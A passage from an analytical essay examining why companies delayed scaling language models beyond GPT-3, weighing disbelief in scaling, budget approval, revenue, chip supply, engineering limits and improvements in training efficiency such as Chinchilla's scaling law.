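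Gwern revised his account in 2022, when a reader of *Are we in an AI overhang?* asked whether he still held it. He replied that both groups had moved enormously towards scaling, DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. He now thought organisational constraints were probably the bigger problem, since neither group seemed able to release products and researchers kept leaving for startups. His original argument could still hold, because Gopher took only twice as much compute as GPT-3, and a group can believe in scale enough to match a competitor without being willing to pay for a run a hundred times larger.

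Doubt about such a run was not foolish. Gwern himself had suspected, from the models published before GPT-3, that the gains from size were beginning to shrink. The GPT-3 paper then gave a formula for the model's prediction error, known as the loss:

loss ≈ 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here *C* is training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3's 3,640 gives a loss of 1.73, and a hundred times as much compute gives 1.39, which is 20% lower. By the same formula, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took about 165 times as much compute, lowers the loss by 22%. A hundredfold increase could therefore be expected to bring roughly the same improvement again. (Gwern describes the earlier step as a halving, but he appears to have used a base-2 logarithm for GPT-2 and natural logarithms for GPT-3. With natural logarithms for both, the drop is about a quarter.) Nobody had a formula for converting loss into abilities,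 let alone into revenue. Gwern asked what a further reduction would bring and said he didn't know.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, based a more careful objection on this gap. Nostalgebraist accepted that the loss would keep falling as developers added compute and data, and that it might fall until only the true randomness of text was left. Nostalgebraist also accepted that a model which predicted text that well would have a large fraction of human abilities, but doubted that models would become noticeably smarter at a rate anyone could afford. The formula is an argument for spending if a noticeable difference takes ten times more compute, but not if it takes a hundred more powers of ten.

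The main evidence was a comparison with BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller than GPT-3. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 by putting a few solved examples into its prompt. On most tasks, it did about as well as a BERT-Large that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on the task itself. Either the prompts failed to bring out much of what GPT-3 could do, or its extra size had added very little, and nostalgebraist thought no amount of prompting could settle which. In a November 2021 addendum, nostalgebraist conceded that researchers had since found a better way to test such models, but knew of no results for one as large as GPT-3.

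These doubts were about intelligence rather than usefulness. Nostalgebraist expected larger models to automate routine language work and called them "highly impactful, but banal". A manager who agreed would still have had a commercial reason to build them, so this scepticism alone cannot explain the low spending.

### How Google shared out its chips

David Luan ran engineering at OpenAI for at least two years and then led Google's work on large language models for about a year. In *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, he recalls waking up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, because he assumed Google would do it first. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had been talking about trillion-parameter models since 2017. Luan believes Google would have beaten OpenAI easily if it had given Shazeer half of its TPUs.

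Google Brain allocated chips through what Luan calls the Brain Credit Marketplace. Researchers received credits and spent them on chips, at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to convince 19 or 20 colleagues to stop their own work. OpenAI's managers instead picked a few large projects and moved people and chips onto them.

If Luan is right, disbelief in scaling does not fully explain why Google did not spend more, because at least one of its most accomplished researchers believed in it but could not commit the company's chips. A market in credits funds a very large project only when many people favour it, while a centralised organisation needs only a few convinced leaders. Luan was recalling events from several years earlier, as a former competitor, and his account makes OpenAI look good. But it fits what Google's co-founder has said since. Search Engine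 Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes Brin, eight years after the transformer paper, admitting that Google "for sure messed up" by underinvesting and not taking the work seriously enough.

The size of the bill may also have mattered. In a later comment, Gwern argued that GPT-3 had reached the limit of what a small industrial budget for computer science research could pay for. He thought a much larger model would still have been cheap by the standards of other industries (he suggested a tenth of the cost of a failed drug candidate), but that no research group could have paid for it out of ordinary funds. A reader of Jones's essay had similarly wondered how many people at Google could sign a cheque for $15 million, Jones's estimate of the cost of GPT-3 including labour.

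The published runs are consistent with such a ceiling. None of the main large models between GPT-3 and GPT-4 has an estimated amortized cost above about $5 million, and GPT-4 then cost about $40 million. We would expect this pattern if research managers could approve a few million dollars by themselves and needed senior executives for more. But we would also expect it if managers could have spent more and saw no reason to, so the ceiling is only an inference.

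### How long it took to copy GPT-3

Cottier's study helps separate the companies that could not build a GPT-3 from those that chose not to. He counted a dense language model as GPT-3-like if it took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. Developers produced nine such models before anyone released a successful replication. He was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company that focused on machine learning and had more than $10 million in capital, working either alone or with a university or state body.

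For the field as a whole, he ranked access to compute as the largest obstacle and expertise in training large models as the second. Each can partly substitute for the other. He estimated that with a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories had the skill and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, a team could afford more failures and less efficient training, and would need only about four people with two years of relevant full-time experience between them.

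Neither obstacle applied to Google or DeepMind. According to Rethink Priorities, the engineering skill, data and computing power were well within their capacity, and their bottleneck was the insight that models like GPT-3 were useful and improved predictably with size. Iulia Turc, a former Google Research engineer who worked on language models, told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to make an equivalent even before OpenAI did, but she was unsure whether it would have been a priority. AI21 Labs had reportedly raised just $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo. If a startup with that little funding could match GPT-3's training run, a shortage of money cannot explain Google's delay.

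The best documented copy is Meta's OPT-175B.

| Cottier's 2022 estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project, from start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |
| Compute for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, with experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |

Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, but most of that time passed before Meta started the project. The project took only 78 days, including 33 days of training, and Cottier reports that another four months passed between the end of training and the paper. Meta therefore started around the middle of October 2021, more than sixteen months after the GPT-3 paper.

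Part of that wait saved Meta money. By Cottier's figures, Meta got a model comparable to GPT-3 for about a seventh of the price. It used NVIDIA's A100 chip, which Cottier considers up to six times more efficient than the V100s used to train GPT-3, and NVIDIA's free Megatron-LM software for training large models across many chips.

Cottier also estimated when experts would have expected a model of GPT-3's size. Extrapolating average growth in training compute gave June 2022, while allowing for models well above the trend gave July 2020. A researcher's remark that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories forward by about a year suggested May 2021. He weighted these estimates at 30%, 50% and 20% and concluded that GPT-3 came 11 months early, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The weights are judgements, and the two trend estimates differ by almost two years, so the 11-month figure is very rough.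 He thought GPT-3 most likely came early because OpenAI was willing and able to buy more compute, and that willingness probably put it ahead of Google.

### What a larger model could earn

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in mid-2020 but has not published what the model earned. Press reports in January 2023 put the company's total 2022 revenue below $30 million and its loss above $500 million. Sales on that scale could have covered the $6–9 million that GPT-3 cost to develop, but they did not justify a $500 million training run, the price of a hundredfold increase on Jones's figures.

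Companies that succeeded also risked attracting imitators. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones discussed this risk as commoditization, where many companies train huge language models and competition drives the profit on each towards zero. Drug companies also face large research bills, but patents protect their discoveries, and Jones saw no equivalent protection for a trained model. A company that expects only a small profit is less likely to put $1 billion into training.

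Jones doubted that this would matter soon, because models could take over so much human work that many companies could profit at once. When a reader suggested at least a 30% chance that Google was right to hold back, Jones answered that the other 70% justified spending a billion dollars to be first with a trillion-dollar technology. Those numbers give an expected value of $700 billion, so the company would break even if it kept one seven-hundredth of that. The argument's weak point is its assumption that one larger run would produce the technology, which nostalgebraist disputed.

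Cottier's dates make the commoditization argument stronger than Jones allowed. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months, and two years later a copy cost a fraction of the original. A company that spends first must earn back the difference before others catch up. Fear of commoditization has also influenced companies' decisions. Luan told Latent Space that his startup Adept concentrated on software agents partly because he expected free models from Meta and heavy spending by the largest companies to squeeze firms that sold only a general-purpose model.

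Google had its own reasons to expect a low return. One reader of Jones's essay could not think what Google would use GPT-3 for, since it probably cost much more to run than the model that completed sentences in Gmail and might add little. Others replied that better representations of text could be worth billions in search and advertising, where Google already used BERT. A chatbot could also embarrass the company. Search Engine Land quoted Brin recalling that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things. OpenAI had less reputation to lose and no search business to protect.

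### How OpenAI paid for its runs

OpenAI started as a non-profit funded by donations, and Gwern argues that it had to change because it believed in scale. Without a rich parent company, it had to attract investors, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, after what Latent Space says was a demonstration of GPT-2. Even the highest estimate of GPT-3's total computing bill, $49 million, is less than 5% of that investment.

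Microsoft invested again in 2021. On 23 January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT launched, it announced a third and much larger investment, reportedly $10 billion. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 by then, so it paid for the largest jump of the period with money raised before it had a popular product.

Microsoft did pay for scale, which counts against the claim that large companies would not, although it made its biggest investment through an outside company, OpenAI, instead of its own laboratory. This may have been easier to approve because a stake in OpenAI keeps some value even if a particular model fails, and Microsoft's own researchers did not have to give up their projects to make room for it. Microsoft has not published its internal reasoning, so this too is an inference.

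### Testing the explanations

Each explanation implies something different about who should have scaled first and what should have persuaded the rest.

| Explanation | Who goes first | When others follow | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of money or skill | The richest and most experienced companies | As costs fall and tools spread | OpenAI went first; the explanation fits startups and universities, but not Google |
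| Disbelief in scaling | Believers, rich or poor | Once results convince them | OpenAI went first; DeepMind matched GPT-3 within seven months |
| No one able to approve a large run | Organisations where a few leaders control the chips | Up to the research budget, then a halt until executives step in | Estimated costs stayed at or below about $5 million until GPT-4 |
| No visible revenue | Companies that can use the model in existing products | After customers appear | OpenAI trained GPT-4 with little revenue; Google's largest increase came after ChatGPT |

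Disbelief best explains the order in which the three laboratories moved. OpenAI had the least money and the strongest conviction, and it moved first. Disbelief explains less well what happened next, because by 2021 DeepMind's researchers clearly took large language models seriously, but they still did not train one ten or a hundred times larger than GPT-3.

ChatGPT provided little new evidence about scaling, so the reaction to it is a partial test of whether a lack of such evidence had held companies back. In May 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Gwern, 2022) predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models freely. In a later note, Gwern calls this his most important mistake and writes that nobody, inside OpenAI or outside it, foresaw how popular a somewhat improved version of an existing model would become with a more convenient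 web interface. After ChatGPT's release, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and concentrate on a competitor, Gemini. Chip sales surged in 2023, and in December Google published Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was trained with more than a hundred times GPT-3's compute.

Executives learned a good deal about demand from ChatGPT and very little about scaling laws. Their strong response suggests they had been waiting for evidence of a market, or for a threat to their own, more than for technical proof. This inference is uncertain because executives who had never followed the research may have learned from ChatGPT that the technology worked at all, in which case their earlier caution was a kind of disbelief. ChatGPT was also free at launch, so it showed that people wanted to use such a model but not that they would pay for it. GPT-4 followed less than four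 months later, and Gwern allows that it might have set off the same rush without ChatGPT's success. In that case, a much larger model would have persuaded companies to build larger models.

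## Could a model a hundred times larger have been built in 2020 or 2021?

In 2020, a company willing to pay for a run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute could not have bought one, although all of these explanations depend on a much larger run being available. It needed about six times as many chips as the largest machines had. A better chip released that year cut the number needed to tens of thousands, and a company that ordered them as soon as GPT-3 appeared might have had them working by late 2021 or 2022. A run ten times larger than GPT-3's was much easier. The hardware and software for it existed in 2021, but nobody published one that year.

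### The number of chips

A hundred times GPT-3's compute is 3.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The number of chips this takes depends on their speed and on how long the developer will wait:

chips = training compute ÷ (achieved speed per chip × length of the run in seconds)

OpenAI got 24.6 trillion operations a second from each V100. At that rate, the run would need about 164,000 V100s to finish in 90 days. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI systems from 2019 to 2025. Of the leading systems in January 2019, Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, had the most chips, with 27,648 V100s. Summit would have needed about 18 months for the run, and the 10,000 chips listed for GPT-3 would have needed four years. Even in March 2025, the largest known system had only 200,000 chips, though they were far faster than V100s.

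Buying the V100s would also have strained NVIDIA's output. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones estimated that GPT-3's chips were worth about 1% of NVIDIA's quarterly sales to data centres, which implies sales of $500 million a quarter. His estimate assumed that the run was spread over a year. To finish a run a hundred times larger in three months, a company would have had to spend $1.6 billion at his price of $10,000 per chip, or about ten months of those sales. Jones gave no source for the 1%, and the share would be smaller if NVIDIA sold more than he thought. But he expected runs of that size by several companies to exhaust the supply, and doubted that NVIDIA could raise production much within months.

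The A100, which NVIDIA released in 2020, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, against the V100's 125 trillion. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) estimates from measured speeds that 1,024 A100s could train GPT-3 in 34 days. At that rate, a run a hundred times larger would need about 38,500 A100s for three months, while NVIDIA's own supercomputer, Selene, had 4,480.

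### Splitting one model across thousands of chips

A developer with enough chips still has to make them work together on one model, and the first obstacle is memory. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) counts 20 bytes per parameter during training: 6 for the parameter itself, 6 for its latest correction and 8 for running averages of past corrections. GPT-3 therefore needs 3.5 terabytes, which is all the memory of about 110 V100s, before it processes any text. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, needs more than 10 terabytes.

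Engineers combine three ways of dividing the work:

- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of each layer of the model. They must exchange results several times per layer, so this works well only among the eight chips inside one server, which have very fast links.
- In pipeline parallelism, each server holds different layers and passes its results to the next. This needs little communication, but servers at the end of the line wait for the first results, and those at the start wait at the end of each batch.
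- In data parallelism, several complete copies of the model process different parts of the batch and then pool their corrections. The number of copies cannot exceed the number of text sequences in the batch.

These methods get in each other's way. Smith and colleagues give a formula for the share of time that a pipeline is busy:

efficiency = m ÷ (m + p − 1)

Here *p* is the number of pipeline stages and *m* is the number of pieces of the batch that pass through each pipeline. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG ran on 280 chips in 35 stages, and each batch held 1,920 sequences. With 8 copies, each pipeline gets 240 sequences and, if they pass through one at a time, is busy 88% of the time. With 12 copies, each gets 160 and is busy 82% of the time. On 38,500 chips, there would be about 137 copies with 14 sequences each, and the pipelines would be busy only 29% of the time. A batch ten times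 larger would raise this to about 80%, but Smith and colleagues warn that too large a batch can make the model worse.

The network can also cancel the benefit of extra chips. Narayanan and colleagues compared their combination of methods with ZeRO-3, software that spreads the model's data over all the chips and fetches each part when needed. For a model of GPT-3's size, going from 768 to 1,536 A100s cut their estimated training time from 43 days to 23. With ZeRO-3 alone, the estimate stayed at 74 days, because extra communication took up the time saved. The comparison favours NVIDIA's software, since developers can combine ZeRO-3 with the other methods, but it shows that with a simple approach, doubling the number of chips could save no time. Jones had guessed in 2020 that engineers could design around the network problem but might need more than a few months to test their solutions.

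### How fast the chips ran

The next table compares the speeds that developers achieved. The earliest figure comes from *Megatron-LM* (2019), which describes the first version of NVIDIA's software.

| Run or test | Chips | Reported speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | Share of maximum | Share without recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Megatron-LM*, 8.3 billion parameters | 512 V100s | 29.5 | 24% | – |
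| GPT-3 | 10,000 V100s | 24.6 | 20% | 20% |
| NVIDIA test, model of GPT-3's size | 1,024 A100s | 140 | 45% | 34% |
| NVIDIA test, one trillion parameters | 3,072 A100s | 163 | 52% | 39% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2,240 A100s | 126 | 40% | 30% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 3,360 A100s | 113 | 36% | 27% |
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | 147 | 47% | 35% |

The last column corrects for calculations that are repeated to save memory. The software discards most of its intermediate results and calculates them again when it needs them, which raises the work from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8. The reported speeds for A100s appear to include the repeated work, and the compute usually listed for OPT-175B, 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, probably does too. OPT-175B, Meta's model, has as many parameters as GPT-3 and was scheduled to train on 300 billion tokens, which gives 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP at 8 operations and 3.15 × 10²³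 at 6. The listed figure makes its training run look 40% larger than GPT-3's, when the two were almost the same size.

Utilization rose between 2019 and 2021, even as clusters grew, because the software improved and larger models gave each chip larger blocks of arithmetic. For a fixed model and batch, however, adding chips made each one less productive. Megatron-Turing NLG, for example, ran only 35% faster with 50% more chips.

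### Failures during a run

These speeds apply only while the chips are working. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures forced Meta's engineers to restart the training of OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times in two months, and estimates that there were more than 70 automatic restarts. The team also replaced over 100 servers. When the model's error shot up, as it sometimes did, the engineers had to return to an earlier saved copy and train more slowly from there.

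Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B. At full speed, the run needed about 33 days of computing, but it lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. An engineer's web page, *OPT-175B*, calculates that the job was running 52% to 59% of the time, depending on whether a missing week is counted. The run's actual length therefore gives a more realistic chip count. If 992 A100s took 63 days for one run of GPT-3's size, doing a hundred times as much work in 90 days would need about 69,000 A100s, or 15 times as many as Selene had.

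A larger cluster also fails more often because it has more chips that can break down. At OPT-175B's rate of about one restart every 14 hours, a cluster of 38,500 chips would stop every 22 minutes. Experience and newer equipment later reduced the failure rate. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites 466 interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the generation after the A100. That is less than a third of OPT-175B's rate per chip, and at that rate a cluster of 38,500 chips would stop about every 70 minutes.

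*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) traces most of the hardware failures in training Falcon-180B, which used 4,096 A100s, to faulty chips with corrupted memory. These chips did not always report an error, so the team ran test calculations before each start to catch them. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* argues that regularly saving progress keeps the losses manageable even on far larger systems. That is probably right for a team with good tools, but in 2021 Meta was losing more than 40% of its time with fewer than 1,000 chips.

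### Supply, buildings and power

Lohn and Musser wrote their CSET study during the global chip shortage of 2020–2022. They report that graphics cards sold for two or three times their retail price in 2021, and that makers of cars, phones and game consoles were also short of chips. This is weak evidence about the A100, since the high prices were for gaming cards. In their data, Amazon and Google kept rental prices for data-centre GPUs flat over these years. But a cloud company can ration scarce chips by making customers wait, without changing the list price.

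Installed hardware shows roughly how long a new chip took to spread. In a dataset from Pilz and colleagues, which covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI computing, V100s made up more than 90% of computing performance between 2019 and 2021. The A100 became the most common chip only by 2023, up to three years after its release. That delay reflects both limited supply and limited demand.

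Supplying enough power to one site would have been a problem. 164,000 V100s would draw about 60 megawatts, assuming the 330 watts per chip measured for GPT-3 plus 10% for cooling and losses. By the same calculation, the 10,000 chips of GPT-3's run drew less than 4 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues put Colossus, the largest system of March 2025, at 300 megawatts. A company in 2020 would have had to find or build a site with 60 megawatts to spare and install a network far larger than any it had run before. Selene used 850 network switches for its 560 servers.

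### The three limits in the CSET study

Lohn and Musser asked how long training compute could keep doubling every 3.4 months, and examined cost, chip supply and engineering separately as possible limits. They projected that, at that rate, a single training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026.

The study assumed flat prices partly because the A100 offered just 5% more operations per rental dollar than the V100. That comparison uses 32-bit arithmetic, but developers train large models mostly with faster 16-bit arithmetic. At the study's rental prices, the A100's maximum 16-bit speed gives about twice as many operations per dollar as the V100's. But the trend is so steep that a twofold improvement would let it continue for only another 3.4 months.

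The study estimated that about 35 million AI accelerators reached data centres each year, and that by December 2025 a training run that kept to the trend would have needed every one of them for three years. This supply estimate is much too high. It assumes that data centres received 37% of NVIDIA's chips because they provided 37% of its revenue, but data-centre chips cost far more than gaming cards, as the study notes. Jones's figures imply a supply of only about 200,000 data-centre chips a year. At that level, training runs on the trend would have exceeded the supply about two years earlier, in late 2023.

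The engineering limit was harder to quantify. Lohn and Musser called the traffic between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and said some experts doubted whether developers could spread a transformer over many more chips at all. They estimated that a model with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters would need at least 7,600 GPUs for a year and cost about $200 million, assuming every chip ran without interruption at the highest speed in NVIDIA's tests. *MegaScale* (2024), which describes training on 12,288 GPUs, still calls communication between chips the major bottleneck, but engineers kept finding ways to reduce the time it took.

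Growth in training compute fell below the trend before it reached any of these limits. On trend, the largest run at the end of 2021 would have used about 275 times GPT-3's compute, which would have taken about 106,000 A100s for three months. No company had a cluster that large, so the trend could not have continued, but the published runs of 2021 used far less compute than existing clusters could supply. A three-month run on all of Selene, at the speeds in the table, would have used about 9 to 14 times GPT-3's compute. NVIDIA and Microsoft used less than three times GPT-3's compute to train Megatron-Turing NLG on Selene.

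The software was ready as well. In April 2021, Narayanan and colleagues estimated that 3,072 A100s could train a trillion-parameter model in 84 days, using almost nine times GPT-3's compute. They had measured the training speed on that many chips but did not do the full run. The first published run with about that much compute was PaLM, a year later, on Google's own chips.

### How much of the delay the limits explain

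OpenAI has not said which chips it used for GPT-4, but they were almost certainly A100s, because it trained the model in 2022 and H100s became widespread only in 2023. At the useful speed NVIDIA achieved in a test with a model of GPT-3's size, it would take about 26,000 A100s three months to perform GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million, which would be about $31,000 per chip, including servers and network. That is plausible compared with about $23,800 for the V100.

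The technology for a run of GPT-4's size was therefore on sale in 2020, but assembling enough of it and learning to run it took time. Summit shows roughly how fast a determined buyer could move. The V100 came out in 2017, and by January 2019 Summit had 27,648 of them. At the same pace, a cluster of 27,648 A100s would have been ready in late 2021 or 2022. It could have done a hundred times GPT-3's training computation in about four months, or more than seven if it had lost as much time as OPT-175B did. So even a company that committed to such a run in mid-2020 would probably have finished no more than about a year before GPT-4.

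Hardware and engineering can explain most of OpenAI's wait between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but much less of the delay at other companies. Google trains on its own TPUs and did not depend on deliveries from NVIDIA, yet it published no model ten times larger than GPT-3 until 2023. In 2021, a training run of that size needed only a few thousand A100s, which a large technology company could have bought for a small part of its annual budget.

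## Did better training methods reduce the need to spend?

Companies could also get a better model without a larger run. In March 2022, DeepMind published Chinchilla, a model that beat Gopher on almost every test with the same amount of compute and a quarter of the parameters. If better methods could replace bigger budgets, they might explain why companies that could afford a few thousand A100s did not use those chips for one huge run.

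### How to divide the compute

By the rule of six, a developer with a fixed amount of compute must halve the number of tokens to double the number of parameters. Scaling laws, which researchers fit to the results of many smaller runs, predict which split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss.

OpenAI's version appeared four months before GPT-3. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found a separate formula for each thing that can hold a model back:

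loss ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076, when the number of parameters *N* is the limit

loss ≈ (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095, when the number of tokens *D* is the limit

loss ≈ (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050, when compute *C*, in petaflop/s-days, is the limit

The exponents are small, so improvement is expensive. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only 5%. To divide a compute budget, Kaplan and colleagues used a fourth formula, in which *S* is the number of times the algorithm adjusts the parameters, assuming very large batches:

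loss ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076 + (2,100 ÷ S)^0.76

Doubling *S* shrinks the second term by 41%, so that term becomes small after enough training. The first term shrinks by only 5% when *N* doubles, and it remains large. Developers should therefore put most extra compute into parameters and stop training long before the model has learned all it can from the text. In the fitted results, the best *N* grows as C^0.73 and the best *D* as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens.

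Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. Their formula is:

loss ≈ E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly random. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training. For a fixed budget of C = 6ND, the loss is lowest where 1% more parameters would help exactly as much as 1% more tokens. This gives:

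best N ∝ C^(β ÷ (α + β)) and best D ∝ C^(α ÷ (α + β))

The fitted α and β were similar, so the two exponents were close, at 0.46 and 0.54. The team also tried two methods that do not depend on this formula. In one, they fixed the compute at nine levels, trained models of many sizes at each level, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. This gave exponents of 0.49 and 0.51, and the other method gave 0.50 and 0.50. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter.

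The two teams disagreed largely because they handled the learning rate differently. This rate sets the size of each adjustment to the model, and developers normally reduce it over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and treated the loss partway through a run as the result of a shorter run. But a model does worse partway through a long run, while the adjustments are still large, than at the end of a run planned to be that short. Hoffmann and colleagues think this error helped make model size look more important than data. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, too few to show how the trend bends at larger sizes.

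### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind tested the new law on Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. It had trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The law implied that the best model for this budget had between 40 and 70 billion parameters, so DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a collection of more varied tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also cost about a quarter as much to run, because it had a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

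The experiment was not perfectly controlled. DeepMind also changed the training algorithm and the tokenizer slightly, and Chinchilla was trained on more text, so its training data was more likely to include some test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to the tests where that was a concern. They also had only one pair of large runs to compare. Still, the new law had predicted the result before DeepMind trained the model, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data.

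The next table applies the rule of 20 tokens per parameter to the training compute of the best-known models. At that ratio, compute is 120 × N², where N is the number of parameters, so the best model size is the square root of (compute ÷ 120).

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by the rule of six | Best size for that compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 51 billion |
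| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 65 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 85 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion |

Megatron-Turing NLG was about six times too large for the compute Microsoft and NVIDIA used to train it. A smaller model trained with the same compute would probably have been better. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that 520 billion parameters is the best size only when training uses 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40 times what the two companies used.

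Following the older scaling law wasted relatively little money. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a developer following the older law needs 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss as one following the newer law. They expect the factor to stay below ten over much of the range that developers use. They assume the newer law is correct, and note that nobody knows which recipe many developers followed. If 3.7 is roughly right for Megatron-Turing NLG, about $3 million of its $4 million amortized cost was wasted, a small sum for Microsoft.

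### Why parameter counts mislead

Megatron-Turing NLG has 7.6 times as many parameters as Chinchilla but took only 1.5 times as much compute to train, because its developers used a fifth as many tokens. The mismatch between parameters and compute was even greater for Google's Switch. Anyone who judged spending in 2021 by parameter counts would have wrongly concluded that it was booming.

After 2022, the same measure, parameter count, would have misled people in the opposite direction. In May 2022, Gwern predicted from the Chinchilla result that no dense transformer would exceed PaLM's parameter count. If developers use their extra compute for longer training, parameter counts can stay flat while training costs keep rising.

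As *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects many users can save money by training a smaller model on more tokens. The makers of Trinity Large, for example, used about 1,300 tokens per active parameter.

### Human feedback and mixtures of experts

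A model that predicts text well doesn't necessarily answer questions well. In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had tuned to follow instructions. In this kind of tuning, people write examples of good answers and rank the model's own attempts, and an algorithm then makes the answers they prefer more likely. This adds little to the computing bill. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists only 5,000 chip-hours for all the tuning after the main training, out of 2.788 million. (Some later models use far more reinforcement learning.)

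Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites a 2023 estimate that a single improvement of this general type, made after the main training, usually helps a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. But tuning needs a capable model to work on. The essay's author, an Epoch AI researcher, thinks human feedback would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

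A mixture-of-experts model saves compute in the main training run because part of the network, the router, sends each token to only a few groups of parameters (the "experts"). DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. A dense model of the same size would have needed 18 times as much compute for the same text, but it would also be more capable. To reach the same capability, a mixture of experts needs about half the compute of a dense model, according to the published estimates that Gundlach and colleagues use. The chips must still store every parameter, so the method saves more arithmetic than memory.

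In 2022 it was not clear that mixture-of-experts designs would help the largest models. Hoffmann and colleagues cited research in which the advantage shrank as models grew, though they suspected that the research understated the benefit because it kept the number of training tokens fixed. The designs have since changed a lot. Gwern had dismissed the early ones as a way to boast about parameter counts, and later noted that the best models of 2025, which use many small experts, hardly resemble them.

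### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute it takes each year to reach a given level of capability. Their estimates vary enormously:

| Estimate | Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), 2012–2023 | 2.1 | – |
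| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most efficient models | 9 | 3–40 |
| Epoch AI, best guess including later tuning | 10 | 2–50 |

The oldest of these, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months. The higher estimates of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, come from combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability and placing 179 models on it. To separate better methods from bigger budgets, they needed to know how far capability rises with compute when the method stays the same. They estimated this from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a recipe. The yearly gain is then:

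gain = exp(yearly rise in capability at fixed compute ÷ rise in capability per unit of log compute) = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The second number is less reliable because it depends heavily on which models are used. The gain is 4 with only the Llama 2 models and about 20 with only Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

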